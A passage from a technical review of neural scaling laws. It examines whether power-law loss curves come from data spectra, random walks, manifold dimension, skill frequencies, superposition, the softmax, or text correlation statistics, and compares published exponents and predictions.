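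They call the other case resolution-limited, where the fixed resource is plentiful enough not to limit the loss. The loss exponent then depends on the data and is typically between 0 and 1. Language model scaling laws are of this kind. With the exponent of 0.103 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for data, halving the loss takes about 840 times as many tokens. Even if leaving an offset out of their fit made the exponent look half its real size, it would still take about 30 times as many. Under variance-limited decay, it takes twice as many.

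*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls any power law with an exponent of 1 "trivial scaling" and notes that trivial and nontrivial scaling occur together. In the random feature model, for example, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ in the scarcer resource $n$, with a relative correction that falls as $1/m$ in the more plentiful resource $m$. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says variance-limited scaling has limited relevance to language models because developers keep increasing both data and model size.

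When a model is trained on random Gaussian data and $T$ is far above $N$, the typical error in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda T}$, which falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, as the central limit theorem might suggest. The loss falls as $1/T$ because it adds up the squares of these errors. Four times as much data therefore halves the typical weight error and cuts the loss to a quarter. Cross-entropy generally behaves the same way, because it is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Below $T = N$, even the weight error does not fall as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Without label noise, it is typically proportional to $\sqrt{1-T/N}$.

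### Nonlinear models learn isotropic data in steps

The features that a nonlinear model computes can have unequal variances even if its inputs have equal variances. In kernel regression, many kernels depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, including the kernels of very wide fully connected networks whose features barely change during training. If the inputs point in uniformly random directions, rotating all of them leaves their distribution unchanged. No direction is special for such a kernel, so all the independent polynomial features of the same degree have the same eigenvalue.

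The eigenvalues thus fall into blocks, one for each degree, and are equal within each block. With $N_{\text{in}}$ inputs, the block of degree $r$ has about $N_{\text{in}}^r/r!$ eigenvalues. For 100 inputs, there are 100 linear features, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved that a model of this kind must learn the blocks in order. If the number of samples is well above $N_{\text{in}}^{\ell}$ and well below $N_{\text{in}}^{\ell+1}$, the model can fit at most a polynomial of degree $\ell$. The loss then plateaus until there is enough data to fit the next degree.

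*Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu et al., 2022) derives the shape of each step. Within the block the model is currently learning, the sample eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, as they do for linear regression on isotropic data. The higher-degree parts of the target, which the model cannot yet fit, act as label noise, and the higher-degree parts of the kernel act as a ridge penalty. The loss can therefore peak near every $T = N_{\text{in}}^r/r!$, even when the labels are noiseless.

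Xiao and colleagues checked this with 24 inputs and up to 24,000 samples, where the formula predicts peaks near 24, 288, 2,304 and 13,824 samples. The simulations closely followed the predicted rises and falls. The peaks were prominent when the kernel gave each degree 32 or 128 times as much total variance as the next. When the ratio was 2 or 8, the peaks disappeared and the loss fell steadily.

A steady fall like this can look like a power law. In these simulations, the degree-$k$ part of the target had variance proportional to $1/k^2$, up to degree 7. The share of the target's variance still unlearned is 34% after the model learns degree 1, 17% after degree 2, 10% after degree 3 and 6% after degree 4. These shares lie close to a power law in the four sample sizes above, with exponent 0.28, even though the inputs are isotropic. With 1,000 input dimensions, however, the first three steps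 would come at about 1,000, 500,000 and 170 million samples, with long plateaus between them.

Unequal input variances break up the blocks. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) calculates the kernel's eigenvalues for Gaussian inputs with a power-law spectrum. As the spectral exponent rises from 0, the eigenvalues within a block spread out and the gaps between blocks shrink, disappearing at an exponent of 1. For exponents below 1, the paper also proves how the loss depends on the target. If the target is a quadratic function of the input with the most variance, the number of samples needed to learn it grows roughly as $N_{\text{in}}^{2(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the spectral exponent, instead of $N_{\text{in}}^2$. If the target depends only on the input with the least variance, the power law doesn't reduce this number.

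Their simulations with 100 inputs agree. When the target depended on the first input, the loss soon levelled off for isotropic data but approached zero for $a = 0.9$. When it depended on the last input, both losses levelled off at the same value. A power-law spectrum therefore helps a nonlinear model only if the labels depend on the high-variance directions. The theorem about the loss does not cover the exponents of about 1.3 found in CIFAR-10.

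These steps limit models with fixed features. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a random feature model needs on the order of $N_{\text{in}}^2$ neurons to do better than a constant guess on a purely quadratic target. A network whose first-layer weights can also be adjusted needs only on the order of $N_{\text{in}}$. Knowing that the inputs are isotropic is therefore not enough to predict the learning curve of a fully trained network.

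### Random labels

So far, only the inputs have been random, and the labels have followed a rule that the model could learn. This is true even of Xiao and colleagues' "random labels", which come from a randomly chosen function. If each label is instead an independent random draw, there is no rule, and no amount of data can help the model predict new labels.

In the linear model, this means $S = 0$, so the noise columns in the table are learning curves for random labels of variance 0.25. The ridgeless model fits its training set perfectly up to $T = N$, while its predictions on new data get worse. Power-law inputs do not help, and at 1,000 samples their noise term is larger than that of the structureless inputs.

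Deep networks can fit random labels too. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), image classifiers reached zero training loss on CIFAR-10 even after every label was replaced at random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the puzzle this poses for classical learning theory. The same networks have low test error when trained on the true labels and high test error when trained on random ones, so their ability to fit any labels does not explain why they generalise.

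The 2016 experiments also scrambled the images. Applying one fixed permutation to the pixels of every image only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix, which leaves the spectrum unchanged. Applying a different random permutation to each image removes the power law. In a greyscale image, every pair of pixel positions then has the same covariance, and all eigenvalues are equal except the one for overall brightness. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, as they did when Gaussian noise replaced the pixels, so memorisation does not require a power-law spectrum. They even began to fit these inputs sooner than real images with random labels.

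### Random strings

For a language model, the simplest random data are strings of tokens drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. When the tokens are one-hot encoded, all the nonzero covariance eigenvalues are equal. Earlier tokens give no information about the next one, unlike in the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used. So with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, no model can average a loss below 11 bits (7.6 nats) per token on new strings.

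A model can still learn that the tokens are uniform. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model. Training an adapter for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on random sequences reduced the average number of bits needed to encode an unseen sequence from 1,068 to about 840. The minimum is 704 bits, the entropy of a sequence. The test loss on random strings can therefore fall at first, but only towards this fixed minimum.

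Any further improvement has to come from memorising the training set. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation in small transformers trained on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. It calculated the amount memorised as the entropy of the training set minus the number of bits needed to encode that set with the model's help. This amount grew with the dataset up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

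One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. If it stored the same amount from a million sequences, it would hold 3.6% of their information, and its training loss would be 10.6 bits per token. With more data, the training loss would rise towards 11 bits, while the test loss could never fall below 11. On real text, by contrast, Morris and colleagues found that the test loss began to fall once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity.

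Other experiments give lower capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random inputs and labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimate 0.5 to 1 bit. Part of the difference may arise because Nguyen and colleagues credit a string only if the model predicts at least 90% of its bits correctly, whereas Morris and colleagues also count partial memorisation. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

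In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this proportionality. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts and searched for the narrowest model that could recall every one. The required width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier linear results to short training and limited tuning.

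However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary item and grows as facts are added. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts $F$, the table has on the order of $F\log F$ parameters. Random facts also contain on the order of $F\log F$ bits, so the information per parameter would stay roughly constant if the table were included. The logarithmic law for width is then compatible with a linear law for total capacity.

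Nguyen and colleagues also found a power law in how quickly models memorise. They trained models on 100,000 random 100-bit strings, with the $k$th most common string appearing at a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Models learned the rarer strings later in training but after fewer presentations. The number of presentations needed was proportional to about $k^{-0.7}$ for 12-layer models and $k^{-0.85}$ for one-layer models. The researchers infer from this that the speed of memorisation grows as a power of training time.

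To test this, they replaced all the strings with new ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. Training on random strings had made the models faster at memorising new strings but no better at predicting strings they hadn't seen.

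## Can scaling laws arise from data without a power-law spectrum?

Scaling laws can arise from data without a power-law spectrum. In the clearest case, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph. Each step goes from the current node to one of its neighbours, all equally likely. The nodes are the tokens, and the model predicts the next one. The graph is an Erdős-Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same independent chance of being connected. The main example has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, or 13 neighbours per node on average.

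These data contain no power laws. For most nodes, the number of neighbours is within about four of the average, so all nodes appear roughly equally often and the covariance of the one-hot tokens is nearly isotropic. The eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix follow a semicircle, as they do for a typical random symmetric matrix. Correlations between tokens in a walk decay exponentially with the number of steps between them.

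The test loss nevertheless followed a power law plus an offset. With the dataset size fixed, the loss exponent for the number of parameters was 1.03 on average, and with the model size fixed, the exponent for the number of tokens was 0.75. As a check, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves with an offset. The table gives the error of these fits as a multiple of the power law's error, along with results for other graphs and for text:

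| Training data | Exponent, parameters | Exponent, tokens | Exponential's relative error, parameters | Exponential's relative error, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 | 58 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 | 3 | 8 |
| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5 | 38 |
| Word-pair (bigram) model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 | 392 |
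| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22 | 60 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11 | 24 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15 | 15 |

A better fit than an exponential is fairly weak evidence for a power law, because many other slowly flattening curves would also fit better. The exponents also change a lot with the size of the graph. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents depend on the fitting range and, for random graphs, on careful tuning of the training settings.

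### How much does counting explain?

The graph is random, but it stays the same throughout training, so there is a fixed table of transition probabilities to learn. The simplest way to learn it is to count how often each node follows each other node. A node with $k$ neighbours has $k-1$ free probabilities, since they must sum to 1. If the node appears $T_v$ times in the training data, counting gives an average excess cross-entropy of about $(k-1)/2T_v$. Rare nodes have larger errors but matter less to the average loss, and the two effects cancel:

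$$L - L_\infty \approx \frac{F}{2T}, \qquad F = 2\times 53{,}292 - 8{,}192 = 98{,}392.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the entropy of the next step, and $F$ is the total number of free probabilities. The decay is variance-limited, and the loss exceeds $L_\infty$ by about 0.05 nats after a million tokens and 0.005 after ten million.

The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is therefore lower than the exponent from counting. The transformers' exponent was higher, at 1.36, on the graph with 50,000 nodes, but that graph has almost four million free probabilities and the poorest fits. Its curve may still be in an early, steep phase like the one linear regression shows just above $T = N$.

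Counting also explains why the exponent for tokens was 0.74 on the scale-free graph, almost the same as on the graph without power laws. In the scale-free graph, the probability that a node has $k$ neighbours falls as $k^{-3}$. However, the formula depends only on the numbers of nodes and edges, which are nearly equal in the two graphs, and not on how the edges are distributed.

A learner could do much better than counting if it assumed that all neighbours are equally likely, because it would then need to see each transition only once. The chance that a given transition is still missing after $T$ tokens is about $e^{-T/106{,}584}$, or less than one in ten thousand after a million tokens, so the learner's loss would fall exponentially. The power law thus comes from how transformers learn these data rather than from a limit imposed by the data. Each model saw its training data only once, so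 more tokens also meant more training steps, and the exponent of 0.75 may partly reflect the speed of optimisation.

### What the random walks mean for the linear theory

The experiment doesn't contradict Maloney and colleagues' theory, which shows that a power-law spectrum is enough to produce a nontrivial scaling law in linear models with squared error. A linear bigram model trained on these walks would also have a loss that falls as $1/T$, which *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* would class as trivial scaling. The experiment does show that a transformer's scaling law is not by itself evidence of power laws in its data.

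The dependence on model size is harder to explain. For isotropic data, the linear theory predicts that loss falls linearly as features are added, rather than as a power law. A shortage of parameters is an unlikely cause, because even the narrowest models in the study, with a width of 128, had about a million parameters in their 8,192 token vectors, ten times the number of free probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily in larger models, and that a perfect optimiser might eliminate the power law in model size. They also suggest that power laws develop in the network's internal activations even though the inputs have none, which would bring the result closer to the linear theory.

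The experiments on text show that data statistics still affect the exponents. The bigram model uses only the frequencies of 33 million token pairs in web text. Across the series from the bigram model to real text, the estimated entropy falls from 5.40 to 3.18 nats per token, because earlier tokens give more information about the next one, and the exponent for parameters falls from 0.98 to 0.50. The exponent for tokens is only 0.55 even for the bigram model. This is expected when many pairs are rare, because counting reaches its $1/T$ rate only after nearly every pair has appeared several times.

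### Smooth functions on a low-dimensional surface

For continuous inputs, a power law can come from geometry. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the common view that a network maps its inputs to a manifold, a curved surface with a much smaller number of dimensions $d$. Suppose that the model divides this surface into $N$ small cubes and fits the target separately in each. The side of a cube is

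$$s \propto N^{-1/d}.$$

If the model predicts a constant within each cube, its typical error is proportional to $s$ and the squared error to $s^2$. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so it can also match the slope of a smooth target. Its error is then proportional to $s^2$, and

$$L \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

Halving the loss takes twice as many parameters when $d = 4$ and about a thousand times as many when $d = 40$. The exponent can be larger than $4/d$ if the target has a special structure.

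Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate randomly initialised "teacher" networks. Between 2 and 19 inputs were active, and these were independent and uniform, so their covariance eigenvalues were all equal. The loss still followed power laws in $N$, and $4$ divided by the loss exponent closely matched the dimension measured from the trained networks' activations. When the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, the exponent matched the six-dimensional part rather than the full nine dimensions. The theory predicts this if the network can learn the two parts separately.

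Bahri and colleagues connect this argument to eigenvalue spectra. In a linear model or a very wide network, a kernel measures how similar the model's features are for two inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional torus and the kernel depends only on the displacement between them. Its eigenvectors are then waves, just as in photographs. If the kernel has $t$ continuous derivatives, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency $k$ falls at least as fast as $k^{-(d+t)}$. As before, counting the waves gives a rank of $i \propto k^d$, so

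$$\lambda_i \lesssim i^{-(1+t/d)}.$$

Typical kernels with this degree of smoothness reach the bound, which gives $\alpha = t/d$. The features that the model computes therefore have a power-law spectrum, which comes from the limited smoothness of the kernel. The data contribute only the dimension $d$. An infinitely smooth kernel would have eigenvalues that fall faster than any power.

This is consistent with the steps and plateaus that kernels show on isotropic inputs, because those appear when the number of dimensions is large. With 1,000 input dimensions, raising the maximum degree of a polynomial from 1 to 2 increases the number of features from 1,001 to 501,501. With 3 input dimensions, going from degree 9 to degree 10 increases it from 220 to 286, so successive steps merge into a smooth curve.

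The geometric account works less well for language. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the final layer of a small GPT-2 model. That measurement satisfies the inequality, since the loss falls faster than $4/d$ predicts, but the theory doesn't determine the exponent. Dimension estimates this large are also unreliable. Bahri and colleagues also found the relation between exponent and dimension less clear for ordinary image datasets than for artificial targets. The argument doesn't obviously apply to random walks, whose tokens have no natural positions on a surface.

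### Skills that differ in frequency

The power law could also lie in what the model has to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on many separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose that a randomly chosen example needs quantum $k$ with probability $p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After the model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the excess loss is

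$$L - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, the last one learned satisfies $T p_n = \text{constant}$. Then $n \propto T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.

Their test used an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for the subtask. Each subtask had its own three bits, and the answer was whether an odd number of them were 1. As predicted, the loss fell roughly as $N^{-0.4}$ and $T^{-0.29}$. The networks learned individual subtasks quite suddenly, but the average loss over hundreds of subtasks fell smoothly.

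In this case, the power law comes from the task. It does not appear in the covariance of the 100 random bits, because they are independent and have equal variance. No single bit is correlated with the answer either. But the dataset does contain a power law, because the subtask markers are one-hot features whose frequencies follow one.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, the changes to the weights that would improve each prediction, and treated each group as a rough stand-in for one quantum. Group sizes should fall with an exponent of $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the loss exponent. They measured a loss exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, so the predicted exponent is 1.083, but group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. They consider the two compatible because they put the uncertainty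 at 0.2 or more. However, an uncertainty of 0.2 would allow any loss exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44. Their loss fit also left out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it nearly doubles the loss exponent, which brings the two values closer but does not reduce the uncertainty in the group-size exponent.

Comparing the two loss exponents tests the account more strictly. The account requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.103 for data and 0.076 for parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the account predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

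The shape of a learning curve cannot show that a model learns discrete skills. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that research on human work such as debugging and repair had independently arrived at the formula $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. It also shows that averaging exponential learning curves with a suitable spread of speeds gives a power law of the same shape.

### Clusters at a critical point

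Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive that power law from percolation theory, the study of randomly connected sites. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule gives the right answer for both, and Brill treats these connections as random, with probability $p$. Connected points form clusters, and each cluster is one skill.

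When $p$ is small, all the clusters are small. Above a critical value, one giant cluster dominates, and learning it amounts to fitting a function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the critical value, clusters of all sizes exist, and the number of size $s$ falls as $s^{-\tau}$, with $\tau = 5/2$ in six or more dimensions. Each of these clusters is low-dimensional, with dimension 4. Discrete skills and a smooth manifold are therefore two regimes of the same model.

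Brill gets skill frequencies by ranking the clusters by size, which gives $s \propto k^{-1/(\tau-2)} = k^{-2}$, or $\alpha = 1$. The predicted loss falls as $T^{-1/2}$ for a model that fits each cluster easily. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.28 for language models, and a later reanalysis of their data gave 0.37. Both are below the predicted 0.5, so Brill concludes that more efficient learning may be possible.

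The ranking step is questionable because it uses the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of at least size $s$, which counts a cluster of a thousand points a thousand times. Counting each cluster once gives $s \propto k^{-1/(\tau-1)} = k^{-2/3}$. That decline is too slow for a scaling law of this kind, because the small clusters together would hold most of the data. The difference could not have appeared in Brill's simulations, because they grew each cluster from a random starting point, which also favours large clusters. The predictions matched these simulations well, but the learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression, not a neural network.

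In this account, the power law comes from the structure of the task and doesn't have to be assumed. But it appears only near the critical value of $p$, and the model has no mechanism that moves $p$ towards that value. Brill argues that people select datasets near it, because well below it there is little to generalise and well above it learning is very slow. That is plausible, but no one has yet measured $p$ for a real dataset.

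### More features than dimensions

A network can also produce a power law through superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this in a small model that compresses a long list of features into a vector of width $m$ and then reconstructs the list from that vector. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error.

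When superposition is weak, the model gives each of the $m$ most frequent features its own direction and does not represent the rest. The loss is then proportional to $\sum_{i>m} p_i$, the same kind of sum as in the skill-based account, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the exponent of the loss would be zero.

When superposition is strong, every feature gets a vector, but the vectors overlap, so an active feature causes errors in the others. The size of these errors depends on the squared overlaps between vectors. In $m$ dimensions, a unit vector's squared overlaps with $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is $1/m$. Even the best arrangement of very many vectors hardly improves on this. With 10,240 vectors in 100 dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least 0.0099,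 compared with an average of 0.01 for random directions. The loss therefore falls as $1/m$.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on 10,240 features whose frequencies fell with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly. With strong superposition, the loss was close to $1/m$ in all three cases. With weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. When superposition is strong, the scaling law thus comes from the architecture, and the data mainly affect its coefficient. But if the frequencies fall very steeply, as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with $\alpha$ above ½, the exponent rises to about $2\alpha$.

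They also fitted the losses of four families of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 for width. In these models, the average squared overlap between output token vectors falls roughly as $1/m$, as the theory requires. But overlaps between random vectors would scale the same way, so this alone is weak evidence for the theory. Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, so part of the fitted exponent may come from depth. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests testing whether the measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change.

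Superposition could explain part of the random-walk results, since those models have to fit 8,192 tokens into as few as 128 dimensions. The number of parameters in those transformers grows at least in proportion to the width $m$, so if loss scales as $1/m$, the parameter exponent can be at most 1. The measured exponent of 1.03 is within error of that limit, but the 2.44 for the largest graph is far above it.

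### A power law from the softmax

The softmax function, which language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities, can slow training so that the loss falls only as a power law in training time. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) finds that when the correct distribution is concentrated on few tokens, the loss falls as $t^{-1/3}$ in training time $t$, whatever the structure of the data.

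A simplified case with two candidate tokens gives the same exponent. Let the correct token's score exceed the other's by $\beta g$, where $g$ varies between examples and training increases the overall scale $\beta$. The loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-\beta g})$. Only examples with $g$ below about $1/\beta$ still have a noticeable loss, so if $g$ is evenly spread near zero, the average loss is $c/\beta$ for some constant $c$. Gradient descent then gives

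$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{c}{\beta^2}, \qquad \beta \propto t^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto t^{-1/3}.$$

Progress slows because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In language models, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found this growing confidence in some attention heads, which use a softmax to choose among earlier tokens, but did not find it in the output layer.

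*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines the effects of the softmax and superposition with a loss that falls as $1/\ell$ with the number of layers $\ell$. When width $m$ and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters $N$ grows as $m^3$, so the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. With one pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to $T$, so the loss also falls as $T^{-1/3}$. Both exponents are close to the 0.35 and 0.37 found in the reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Liu and Gore conclude that the data determine only the coefficients of language-model scaling laws, not their exponents.

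The bigram experiments are difficult to reconcile with that conclusion. Barkeshli and colleagues used the same two-layer design and vocabulary for bigram sequences and web text, but the exponent for parameters was 0.98 on the bigram sequences and 0.50 on the web text. However, Liu and Gore expect their exponents only in large, well-trained models, and these models were small. The next token is also much less certain in a bigram sequence than in real text, so the softmax argument may not apply. A more direct test would be to train much larger models on datasets whose next-token distributions are equally concentrated but whose other statistics differ.

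## How well do data statistics predict the scaling of trained networks?

If the statistics of a dataset determine how fast a network's loss falls, measuring them should be enough to predict the scaling law before training. A strong version of this idea holds that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data, and that every sufficiently expressive architecture will show a power law on large natural datasets. In this view, architecture still affects the coefficients, so some designs scale better than ordinary transformers, and a network that cannot represent important properties of the data may do worse than a power law.

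This view usually explains scaling by the covariance spectrum. It assumes that nonlinear networks, like linear ones, learn the principal directions of their inputs at speeds proportional to the eigenvalues. It also assumes that learning a direction lowers the loss in proportion to its eigenvalue, which is true only if the target depends equally on all directions. The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used are evidence against this explanation because their tokens have a nearly isotropic covariance. The data could still determine the exponent through other statistics, and the most direct test on language models uses two of them.

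### How much context can a model use?

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a language model needs enough text to learn how a distant token affects the next token. More data lets the model use longer contexts, which make the next token easier to predict.

The first statistic measures how strongly tokens $n$ places apart are related. For each pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, define

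$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P(\mu \text{ and, } n \text{ places later, } \nu) - P(\mu)\,P(\nu).$$

At $n = 0$ this is the ordinary covariance matrix of one-hot tokens. At larger $n$, its largest singular value gives the strength of the strongest association at that distance, which falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. (Here $\beta$ has nothing to do with the density exponent of a spectrum.)

A training set of $T$ tokens gives each entry of this matrix with a sampling error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. An association stands out from the noise only if it is larger than that error, so the longest usable distance $n^*$ satisfies

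$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto T^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n^* \propto T^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.88$, using associations ten times further back takes about 58 times as much text.

The second statistic is the conditional entropy $H_n$, the average uncertainty about the next token given the $n$ tokens before it. It falls towards a limit $H_\infty$ that remains however long the context is, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the difference shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$. A model that makes perfect use of the last $n^*$ tokens and ignores all earlier ones has a loss of $H_{n^*}$, so

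$$L(T) - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto T^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Real models do not use the available context perfectly. Suppose that the extra loss from imperfect use of the $n$-th previous token falls as $T^{-\nu}$ once that token becomes usable:

$$\mathcal E_n(T) \propto n^{-(1+\gamma)}\left(\frac{n^{2\beta}}{T}\right)^{\nu}.$$

When this is summed over all distances from 1 to $n^*$, the distances near $n^*$ dominate if $\nu$ is larger than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, and the sum falls as $T^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, like the main term. If $\nu$ is smaller, short distances dominate and the sum falls only as $T^{-\nu}$. The loss exponent is therefore the smaller of $\nu$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$. Text statistics alone determine it only if the model learns quickly enough within its usable context that $\nu$ exceeds $\gamma/(2\beta)$.

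### Predictions for two text collections

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText. They measured $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting cannot give $H_n$ for long contexts, because their tokeniser's vocabulary of 8,192 already allows 67 million possible contexts of two tokens, so they estimated $H_n$ from the losses of trained models. A model's loss when it sees exactly $n$ previous tokens is never below $H_n$, and for small $n$ the loss stopped changing as they added training data. They fitted $\gamma$ to the losses in that range of $n$.

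| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted loss exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the 5 smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured on the 8 smallest | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured on the 12 smallest | 0.149–0.175 | – |

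The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They come from GPT-2-style transformers, with 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. For each dataset size, Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data, and checked whether a larger model would do better. The amount of text was therefore the main limit on the loss.

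The agreement is good for a formula with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. The two text collections also gave different exponents with the same architecture, as expected if the data determine the exponent. Both exponents are small, so at the predicted rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText.

The prediction depends on neural networks more than it appears from the formula, because $\gamma$ comes from the losses of trained models. However, the value of $\gamma$ does not seem to depend on the kind of model. On TinyStories, entropy curves were consistent across Llama-style transformers, Mamba (which is not a transformer), and infini-gram (which predicts from matching strings in the corpus).

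A second problem is that the formula describes the excess loss above the limit $H_\infty$, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight log-log lines to the total loss and the total entropy, as if $H_\infty$ were zero. The test is still valid, because if the loss equals $H_{n^*}$, the slope of the loss curve is the slope of the entropy curve divided by $2\beta$ for any value of $H_\infty$. But the fitted exponents are only local slopes, and they should shrink as the loss approaches $H_\infty$. The TinyStories estimates do fall as larger datasets are included in the fit, though this could also be because the usable context was approaching the longest context the models could read. The exponents are also not comparable with those of Barkeshli and colleagues, who allowed for a limit.

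### Do the curves for different contexts collapse?

The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length. Let $L_n(T)$ be the loss when the model predicts from exactly $n$ tokens. If $H_\infty$ is negligible, then

$$L_n(T) = n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(\frac{T}{n^{2\beta}}\right),$$

with the same function $\ell$ for every $n$. For TinyStories, a context of 32 tokens should need about 11 times as much data as a context of 8 tokens to reach the same stage of learning, and its loss at that stage should be 64% as large. Multiplying each loss by $n^\gamma$ and dividing the dataset size by $n^{2\beta}$ should put all the curves on top of each other.

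The curves did collapse for the GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved $\beta$ outside its measured range. This is stronger evidence than the overall exponent, because few of the many mechanisms that could produce a slope of about 0.18 would also align a whole family of curves.

The Llama-style models trained on TinyStories are an exception. Their curves collapsed best with $\beta$ near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With that value, the formula gives a loss exponent of 0.25, yet their overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. A single value of $\beta$ should explain both the collapse and the learning curve, but it doesn't for these models, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave the discrepancy unresolved.

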